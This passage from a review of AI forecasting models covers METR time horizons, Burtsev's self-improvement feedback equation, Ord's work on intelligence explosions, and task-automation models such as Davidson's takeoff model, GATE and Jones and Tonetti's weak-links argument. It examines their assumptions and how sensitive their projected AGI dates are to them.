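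Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same company's data. He puts the horizon at 80% success at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. So on real work, the horizon for reliable performance may grow more slowly than the horizon for success half the time. Five months of one company's estimates are too few to fit a ceiling to, for the same reason that two AGI scores were too few.

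A ceiling is even harder to estimate for tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

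### If a breakthrough can restart growth

Ge and colleagues can account for horizons that keep rising, because they predict a plateau only if no new breakthrough matches reasoning in scale. Such a breakthrough would add another logistic curve to the product, and growth would continue.

Stacked curves of this kind can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. If each breakthrough eventually multiplies the horizon by ten, and one arrives every two years, the horizon grows tenfold every two years on average. A modeller who sees only the total can't distinguish this from a single process growing at a steady rate, although only the stacked curves would level off if breakthroughs stopped.

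Any result can then fit the model, because a modeller can claim confirmation if horizons level off and infer a breakthrough if they don't. To make a testable prediction, the modeller has to say in advance what would count as a new component and measure the existing ones separately.

OpenAI has published data that allow a partial check on base ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the company's figures for how well its models predict text after initial training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little. This supports Ge and colleagues' view that base ability had stalled while reasoning improved. But the measure began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

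A single logistic curve can't level off and then start rising quickly again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and the measure covers only one company and one stage of training. If the graph is right, the two-component model wrongly predicted the course of a component it had fitted well until then. Someone could still make the model fit by counting the new improvement as a third component, but only after seeing the data.

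A modeller could instead estimate how often breakthroughs arrive. Ge and colleagues' data span just under seven years and contain one breakthrough, the introduction of reasoning. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of another within two years is about 26%. But a rate estimated from one event is so uncertain that the 95% interval for this chance runs from 1% to 81%. The model is therefore compatible with both an almost certain plateau and probable further growth over that period.

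## Models with feedback between capability and research

The curves fitted to METR's time horizons extend a past trend without representing what causes progress. If AI systems help to build their successors, the pace of progress depends on how capable the systems already are. A modeller then has to decide how strong this feedback is and how quickly further progress gets harder.

### Burtsev's growth equation

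Burtsev describes the growth of capability x with one equation:

dx/dt = r · (1 − x/X)^β · exp(Φ)

The baseline pace of research is r. The frontier term, in brackets, falls from 1 towards 0 as capability approaches X, the effective limit of the current research paradigm. β sets how steeply it falls. With X = 1 and β = 2, researchers halfway to the limit make a quarter as much progress as they do today for the same effort.

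exp(Φ) is the factor by which AI speeds up research. As capability rises, Φ increases at a rate of χ · a. The recursive gain, a, measures how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that potential that remains after testing, training and deployment. In Burtsev's model, χ rises from 0.5 today towards 1. χ can be high even when people stay closely involved, as long as they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. The model also includes a delay, τ (tau), because an improvement helps researchers only once it is part of a working system. In the main scenarios, Φ depends on capability half a year earlier.

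Burtsev defines x as a weighted average, over a fixed set of tasks, of the logarithm of how many times cheaper each task has become. With equal weights, a system that makes one task 100 times cheaper and leaves another unchanged scores the same as one that makes both 10 times cheaper. Strength on one task can therefore fully make up for weakness on another, so a system could cross the AGI threshold with a serious gap in its abilities.

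### Dates without feedback

Without feedback, exp(Φ) is 1. With X = 1 and β = 2, the time to reach a capability of x is

T(x) = x / (r · (1 − x))

Reaching a threshold of 0.5 takes a time of 1/r, and reaching 0.8 takes 4/r. Burtsev set 1/r to 24 years so that AGI, at a threshold of 0.5, arrives in 2050, counting from 2026. He took that date from the median answer of a panel of 205 experts, so the AGI date is an input to this version of the model. If r stays the same, an AGI threshold of 0.4 moves the date to 2042, and a threshold of 0.6 moves it to 2062.

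The superintelligence date depends even more on the chosen values. Raising a threshold by 0.01 adds about one year near 0.5 and about six years near 0.8. The next table shows the effect of varying the frontier's shape and position. Where β changes, r is adjusted to keep AGI in 2050.

| Values | AGI (0.5) | Superintelligence (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Burtsev's: β = 2, X = 1 | 2050 | 2122 |
| β = 1 | 2050 | 2082 |
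| β = 3 | 2050 | 2218 |
| X = 1.5 | 2044 | 2067 |
| X = 0.9 | 2053 | 2199 |
| X = 0.8 | 2058 | Never |

Using the expert date for a world without feedback is also questionable. The experts were presumably estimating when AGI will actually arrive, allowing for any help AI gives researchers. If so, Burtsev's feedback scenarios count some of that help twice.

### A tipping point in the loop

A gain in capability has two opposing effects on later research. It speeds research up through feedback, and it slows research down because the easier discoveries are now used up. Burtsev compares these effects with a reproduction number, by analogy with the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect:

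R = χa / σ, where σ = β / (X − x)

The frontier's hardness, σ (sigma), is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When a = 3, a gain of 0.01 from today's capability makes research about 2% harder and raises productivity by about 1.5%. R, the productivity gain divided by the added difficulty, is therefore 0.75. At a capability of 0.2, the same gain makes research 2.5% harder and raises productivity by 2.6%, so R is just above 1. At 0.5, it makes research 4% harder and raises productivity by 3%, so R is back to about 0.75.

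While R is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, but when R is below 1, the effects of an improvement fade. The tipping point at R = 1 depends on the feedback loop, whereas the modeller chooses the level of capability that counts as AGI. In the example, gains amplify only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, which is below the AGI threshold of 0.50. A system can also reach AGI without R ever rising above 1.

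Fast progress doesn't show that the loop has passed its tipping point either. The baseline pace r isn't in the formula for R, so doubling r by hiring more researchers would make capability grow faster without making the loop self-amplifying. Progress can also look ordinary when the loop is just past its tipping point. With a = 3, the feedback and the increasing difficulty nearly cancel out, and the pace of progress stays within about 15% of today's all the way to the AGI threshold.

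Amplification ends as capability nears X, because σ grows without limit there. A breakthrough that moves the frontier outwards can restart amplification. If X rose from 1 to 1.5 when capability was at 0.5, R in the example would double from about 0.75 to 1.5. Breakthroughs can therefore let growth continue past an earlier limit in Burtsev's model, as in the stacked logistic curves of Ge and colleagues.

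### The feedback scenarios

Burtsev simulated four feedback strengths, keeping everything else the same. The times below are in years from 2026, and the third column follows from his formula for R.

| Scenario | Recursive gain a | Capability range where R is above 1 | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | None | 21.4 | 74.1 |
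| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Stronger feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence much more than it shortens the wait for AGI. Moving from no feedback to the strongest feedback reduces the wait for AGI to about a fifth of its original length and the gap from 72 years to less than six months. Even feedback that never amplifies brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

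The threshold also matters less when feedback is strong. Without feedback, moving the AGI threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would delay AGI by 72 years. In the rapid scenario, the same change would delay it by less than half a year. A modeller who expects strong feedback therefore has less need to settle the definition of AGI, but needs a good estimate of a. Burtsev says that no direct empirical estimates constrain a, β or the steepness of the rise in χ, and that he chose values to produce different kinds of behaviour.

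The delay limits the speed of amplification. If R is 2 and the delay is half a year, an extra gain in capability can double at most once every half year, no matter how much compute researchers add. In the rapid scenario, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 0.45 years, which is shorter than the delay, so all the AI help that produces superintelligence comes from systems below the AGI threshold.

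### Several laboratories and limited hardware

Improvements can also spread between organisations. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory's feedback loop amplifies improvements on its own, but the two together do, because each unit leads to 1.1 more. Burtsev applies this idea to three networks, starting from the weak supercriticality scenario.

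| Network | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

Global competition reaches AGI first because of its greater effort, but the open ecosystem reaches superintelligence first. Burtsev changed the effort, the delay and the links between laboratories at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of openness. He calls the settings illustrative.

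Hardware can limit capability in the model because a system needs enough compute to run. The minimum rule applies again, so the capability people can deploy is the lower of what the software can do and what the hardware can support. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the supply of compute grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year.

In the weak supercriticality scenario, the software takes 11.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence. If the hardware supply at AGI is eight times what AGI needs, then by his formulas there is enough hardware for superintelligence after 10.1 years, so hardware causes no delay. If the supply is only twice what AGI needs, hardware takes 15.6 years and delays superintelligence until then. If it is three-quarters of what AGI needs, AGI itself arrives more than a year after its software is ready.

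### Delays and infinite growth

In some simpler feedback models, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. An example is dA/dt = A², in which doubling capability A quadruples its rate of growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that this can't happen if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least a fixed minimum time. Only a finite number of trips can then occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

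Ord uses a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 to show why the minimum time for a doubling matters. In the model, AI systems do the research and run on computers whose speed doubles in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed remains finite, reaching 32 times its starting value after four years and 512 times after five.

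Ord expects growth to settle into a fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and then to level off at a ceiling. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly expect that obstacles will typically bend such growth into an S-curve, but they leave open when those obstacles will take effect.

Ord lists several factors that could set the height of the ceiling, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data and intelligence itself. Burtsev's X represents only the current paradigm, so a plateau at X would not show that a different paradigm must stop there.

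### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues have attempted a rough measurement. Their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), derives a condition closely related to Burtsev's, under which progress accelerates even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. It multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

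Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be only 4% per point. However, they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest point.

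The 15% requirement is just as uncertain. One of the listed estimates has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. All else equal, that would lower the requirement to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be growing much faster. The published figures are therefore consistent with the requirement being either met or missed.

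Even a clear result would apply only to the present. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range of capability can't establish whether growth will eventually explode, unless the modeller already knows the shape of the curve beyond that range. In Burtsev's weak supercriticality scenario, for example, R rises above 1 but falls below it again well before AGI, so a current value above 1 could be misleading.

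### A bottleneck inside the loop

Burtsev combines all research abilities into x, but AI may be much better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that requires two processes, of which AI can improve only one. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and A₂ is that of the other. Apart from a factor of two, this is the harmonic mean.

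Suppose each of the two processes uses half the compute at first. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55% of the original amount, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Making it 100 times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.98, and no further improvement to the second process can take that factor past 2.

The feedback weakens as the second process improves. At first, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first process. A forecaster who measured the feedback early in the spurt would overestimate how long the spurt could last.

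The bottleneck can also be outside the feedback loop. AI research may depend mostly on narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a clear measure of success. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in those abilities could accelerate while progress in the broader abilities the economy needs does not. A modeller who defines the AGI threshold by broad ability therefore can't use the speed of AI research alone to predict when it will be reached.

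A system could reach infinity on some narrow measures without being general AI. If it fails on 10% of tasks, it completes about ten tasks per failure. At a failure rate of 0.1% it completes about a thousand, and at zero the number is infinite. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the system might still be unable to learn continually or come up with original ideas.

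### A simulated plateau from excess complexity

Other simulations have a composite capability index but no research feedback. In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) propose that AI may become unstable once it is too complex. They built an agent-based model, which simulates many separate units, or agents, that each follow simple rules. Each agent is a benchmark with a score between 0 and 1. The index is the average score and also serves as the measure of complexity.

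Each score starts at random between 0 and 0.7. At every step until the index reaches 0.8, a score P changes by

random gain / (1 + P)

The random gain averages between 0 and 0.05, so progress slows somewhat as scores rise. Once the index passes 0.8, each score instead moves up or down by random noise that averages zero. Susnjak and colleagues ran 200 simulations across systems of 2, 5, 10 and 20 benchmarks, and found steady improvement followed by erratic performance.

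That result comes directly from the rules. Growth stops at 0.8 because the growth equation no longer applies there, and scores become erratic because the new equation consists of noise. Susnjak and colleagues state that 0.8 is arbitrary. If every benchmark started at 0.35 and improved at the average rate, the index would reach 0.8 after about 28 steps. If the equations switched at 0.6 instead, the plateau would begin after about 15 steps and at a lower level. Systems with more benchmarks had steadier averages because an average of more independent random numbers varies less.

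The simulation tests a method of detecting the switch from changes in the spread of scores. The method found the switch within ten steps in 63% of new simulations with 2 benchmarks and 96% of those with 20. A journal version of the paper (Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with two established techniques. The method might help people notice instability in a real system, but its success at finding a switch built into a simulation is no evidence that real AI has one.

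Susnjak and colleagues also argued in 2024 that language models would probably level off before becoming complex enough for this instability, partly because they could not truly reason or plan. That argument is separate from the simulation, and later results are strong evidence against it. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

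*Jolting Technologies* (2025) also simulates a composite index, based on measures such as how many tasks AI agents complete and how efficiently. It generates exponential and logistic curves, along with "jolting" ones in which acceleration increases, and tests whether an algorithm can tell them apart. The paper uses artificial data because long, consistent records of agents' performance are hard to obtain. Its curves can't be used to predict when general AI will arrive, because the modeller chose their shapes in advance.

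Some feedback models concern the effects of AI rather than the transition to general ability. Moosavihaghighi studies changes to human life on the scale of the industrial revolution. RAND, a research organisation, simulates two economies competing over AGI, with feedback between the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. It varies how strongly hardware limits deployment, but the outcome it studies is the gap between the leader and the follower.

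### Adding regulation to the loop

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built the 2026 model of capability, public harm and regulation mentioned earlier. The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, where a capability of 1 means full AGI. Many of the model's assumptions stop holding at that point, so it can't describe what happens afterwards.

In the main reinforcing loop, better AI leads to better research tools and more investment, which lead to better AI. Safety research forms a balancing loop. It benefits from more capable AI but has to keep up with the risks that such AI creates. In another balancing loop, harm and loss of control increase public anger, which leads to regulation that slows capability growth. Activists speed up this loop, and industry lobbying obstructs it.

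The team chose the model's structure by writing plain-language accounts of cause and effect, looking for research that supported or contradicted them, and turning the most important ones into equations. When a simulated outcome seemed implausible, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. The model still makes some simplifications, such as replacing sudden scandals with a smooth rate of incidents.

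The team also built a smaller model of capability and a limiter, such as regulation. It found that capability levels off only if the gap between the two turns into new limits faster than it turns into new capability. The following pair of equations behaves in this way:

dC/dt = g · (C − L)
dL/dt = c · (C − L)

C is capability and L is the limiter. The gap between them raises C at rate g and L at rate c. Suppose C starts at 0.1, L starts at 0, and g is 0.30 per year.

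| Rate of new limits, c | Where capability levels off | Years until full AGI (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Never |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | Never |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 77 |
| 0.30 | No limit | 30 |
| 0.25 | No limit | 18 |

The tipping point is at c = 0.30, where the two rates are equal. As in Burtsev's model, it differs from the AGI threshold. At c = 0.33, capability levels off only after passing 1. Lowering c from 0.35 to 0.33 changes the time to AGI from "never" to 77 years, and nobody can measure political response that precisely. The team didn't have time for a sensitivity analysis of its full model and left it for later.

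### Do precise numbers disguise guesses?

The main objection to such models is that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. A value of 0.4 for public anger looks like a measurement even if someone made it up. Burtsev reports that AGI takes 21.35 years in his smooth scaling scenario, a figure precise to within about four days, although the strength of the feedback is unknown. He says that his scenarios are conditional and not forecasts, but people can easily repeat the figure without the conditions.

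The AI Safety Camp team replies that being precise exposed its assumptions. When team members had to calculate with vague ideas that had seemed fine, they became uncomfortable with them and recognised more gaps in their knowledge. On this view, the causal diagram is the main product, and the simulated curves are mostly a check on its consistency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a similar defence of detailed scenarios, that critics have to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a scenario can be implausible overall even if each step is plausible.

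The reply is convincing as an account of what modellers learn, but it doesn't make the projected dates more reliable. A team that revises its model whenever the results look wrong will end up with results that look right to it, so the plausibility of those results is weak evidence that the model is correct.

Publishing a model's assumptions helps only if readers examine them. Susnjak and colleagues published their equations, so anyone can see that their model assumes the plateau. But they conclude that their findings support a "very cautious outlook" on whether current methods can reach AGI, and a reader who saw only that conclusion could easily mistake the plateau for a finding.

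## Models that count automated tasks

Burtsev had to choose a value for AGI because no point on his scale means "general". Other modellers score AI by the share of human tasks it can do, which makes 100% the natural threshold. The date of AGI then depends on how much computing power full automation requires and how much the remaining human tasks slow AI research in the meantime.

### Compute thresholds based on the brain

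The earliest models compared computers with the brain and did not include tasks. The forecasting group AI Futures Project reports in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the roboticist Hans Moravec based his predictions on the number of operations the brain performs per second. In 1988 he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons in about 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

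In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than to run one. She also counted better algorithms as equivalent to extra computation. Her median date was 2050.

Comparisons with the brain give more than one threshold, however. According to *GATE* (2025), a technical paper by Epoch AI, Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life. Her central estimate for training transformative AI was about 3 × 10³⁶, more than a trillion times higher. The largest training run in the paper used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so AI had passed the first figure but was far below the second.

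### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson added tasks to this approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His index is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts if organisations could profitably automate it with AI within a year of making this a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

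This index is a weighted average, so one task that AI can't do lowers it only slightly. But with the threshold at 100%, that one task prevents a crossing, as it would under the minimum rule.

The model relates the index to effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

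If software efficiency doubles, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Davidson assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that AI able to do 20% of them would need 10³², which is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less. He called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary.

The evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. He also extrapolated from human brain sizes. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a tenfold larger brain would gain 120 points, which suggested a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

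To estimate how quickly AI would cross the gap, Davidson assumed that investment would rise sharply once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. He estimated from past data that each doubling of total research spending produces about five doublings of computation per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. In his full simulation, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with the research, and about five if it does a growing share of it.

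A simplified version shows where most of that difference comes from. Suppose the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks left to people, so progress is twice as fast with 40% left as with 80%. At a constant speed of 1, automating the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. With the acceleration, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster.

### What changes Davidson's date

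Davidson compared his dates with those from Cotra's method for three combinations of requirement and gap.

| Operations needed for full automation | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Across the table, the requirement rises a millionfold and Davidson's date moves by 12 years. The dates would differ more if the gap stayed the same. For a given requirement, a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier, because AI starts to help with research at a lower level of effective compute. A wider gap also slows the transition from 20% to 100% automation.

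Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from his ranges. The median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10% chance of reaching it before 2030 and at least a 10% chance of not reaching it before 2100. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹, the median date moved to 2034. He ranks the requirement as the most important factor for the speed of the transition, the gap as the second, and the strength of the bottleneck from unautomated research tasks as the sixth.

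### How far the remaining tasks limit the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work, and AI does 90 hours of that work instantly. People still need 10 hours for the rest, so the project can finish at most 10 times faster. If AI did 99 hours of the work, the project could finish at most 100 times faster.

This limit assumes that extra AI work can't replace any of the remaining human work. If better computer analysis lets a researcher manage with fewer interviews, for instance, the limit is looser. Davidson represents this with the CES function described earlier, whose exponent economists usually write as ρ (rho). If AI automates a share x of equally important tasks and its output on them is unlimited, then for ρ below zero,

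maximum speed-up = (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

One factor of 1/(1 − x) comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, which increases the number of people per task. The rest comes from substitution. The table shows the limits when AI has automated 90% of tasks, including the limit if nobody changes tasks.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Limit if people move | Limit if people stay |
|---|---|---|---|
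| Towards −∞ | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 16 | 1.6 |
| −2.3 | 0.3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | About 350 | 35 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1,000 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Davidson's best guess is −0.5, so in his model 90% automation gives at least a tenfold speed-up, provided AI keeps up with people on the tasks it has taken over. The maximum speed-up is a thousandfold, but that would require an enormous AI workforce. If AI did 1,000 times as much of each automated task as people used to do, the speed-up would be about 280-fold.

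Machines and equipment are another limit in Davidson's model, which assumes that neither people nor AI can do the equipment's share of the work. His self-described wild guess is that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

### What GATE changes

Davidson assumed how fast investment would grow. In Epoch AI's GATE model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and everything else to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Automation raises output, which pays for more AI. Expanding the chip supply quickly is expensive because costs rise much faster than the amount added.

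*GATE* also gives an explicit formula for the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here C is effective compute, T is the amount needed for full automation, and f₀ is the share of tasks AI can do at the start. The share stays at f₀ until effective compute reaches C₀, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. By default, f₀ is 10%, T is about 3 × 10³⁶, and the share rises over the last 55% of the distance from the largest training run to T, measured in orders of magnitude.

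| Effective compute | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ (start of 2025) | 10% |
| 4 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| 10³² | 32% |
| 10³⁴ | 62% |
| 10³⁶ | 92% |
| 3 × 10³⁶ | 100% |

This line doesn't flatten near the top as a logistic curve does, so the last ten percentage points take no longer than the ten before them if effective compute grows steadily. In Song's model, by contrast, the share only approaches 100%. Epoch AI assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough compute, so GATE can't represent AI failing to automate the last few.

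The paper allows T to range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year from the start of 2025, full automation would come in 2039 at the low end, 2046 with the default and 2055 at the high end. The paper also allows a wide range for the gap. Automation starts to rise at about 10³² operations if the climb takes up 40% of the distance instead of 55%, and at about 10²⁸ if it takes up 80%.

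GATE's own date is earlier than 2046 because its planner invests an enormous amount in AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Accounting for investors' uncertainty and for research benefits that go to other firms lowers this only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho offer several possible reasons why real investment is so much lower, including that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

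The default value of ρ is −0.65, within a range of −5 to −0.2. Potlogea and Ho found that the economy can grow by over 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that much lower values of ρ usually don't prevent a large acceleration within five years. When the model includes investor uncertainty, research spillovers and workers who can't change tasks, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation. Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, so these results are better evidence about how the model works than about the economy.

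A single measure of effective compute can also hide a bottleneck. The *GATE* paper cites an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ physical operations. In the default settings, better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by at most 10,000, and letting AI think for longer substitutes for at most about 300 times as much training. Even with both gains, reaching 3 × 10³⁶ effective operations would take a training run of about 10³⁰ physical operations, which is within the range where these delays might become a severe limit.

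### The weak-links argument

The economist Charles Jones expects AI to improve quickly but economic growth to speed up much more slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had available in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, and argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of them.

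Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They begin with an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all others stays the same. If the automated tasks account for a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 1%, or by 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. For cognitive work worth a third of the economy, the formula gives a gain of about 19%, though Jones and Tonetti report 18%.

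These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose instead that cognitive work, other labour and capital each account for a third of the economy, and that all the cognitive workers move to other labour when cognitive work becomes infinitely productive. With the same elasticity and no extra capital, output rises by about 48%. This is a large gain, but still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

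Their evidence for a low elasticity includes the share of US income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously. The CES function predicts this fall when an input becomes abundant but can't easily replace other inputs. They also argue that estimates of substitution between capital and labour are an upper bound on substitution between tasks, because firms can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks. GATE's default elasticity comes from estimates for the whole economy, so on this argument it is probably too high.

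In the full model, automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas. If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060.

Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, infinite productivity at the other 95% eventually makes the economy about 3.6 times larger, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If AI and robots can do everything, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti simulate both outcomes because their historical data can't determine which is right.

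The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. On their figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was actually half as fast as they estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two sides disagree largely because economists see weak links as a serious constraint. But models with weak links can also produce rapid growth. In GATE, which has weak links, growth accelerates long before full automation.

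The speed of automation matters at least as much as the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti base that speed on how fast machines improved in the past, whereas GATE derives it from growth in effective compute. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, so it predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario in the version of their work it criticizes has growth of 13% by then.

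That objection is strong for computer work but weaker for physical work. Epoch AI acknowledged in its 2025 announcement of GATE that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, although robots would often be necessary. Jones and Tonetti write that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a house or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

The weak-links argument is also mainly about economic growth rather than AI capability. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones accepts continued rapid gains in capability. AI could therefore pass Davidson's threshold for cognitive tasks years before the economy grew much faster. Weak links would delay AI in reaching that threshold only if they slowed AI research.

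### Does experiment compute limit AI research?

The likeliest weak link in AI research is the computing power needed for experiments, which Sanders raised in his exchange with Christiano.

Suppose research output is a CES function with equal weight on labour and experiment compute. If labour becomes unlimited while compute stays the same, output rises by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the limit is 4. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, it is about 1.35. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit.

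Davidson treats compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck. Even allowing for it, he gives a 65% chance that AI could, for a time, improve its own software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and he expects AI that can do all cognitive tasks to lead to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project accepts that experiment compute limits the gains from automated coding. Its model relies more on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If better taste makes each experiment ten times as informative, the same chips support ten times as much progress, so the fourfold limit becomes fortyfold. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

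Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, adds that companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. This seems plausible, since today's methods developed when researchers were scarce. But the move would help only if such research could produce the same advances, and the models rely on assumptions about that rather than measurements.

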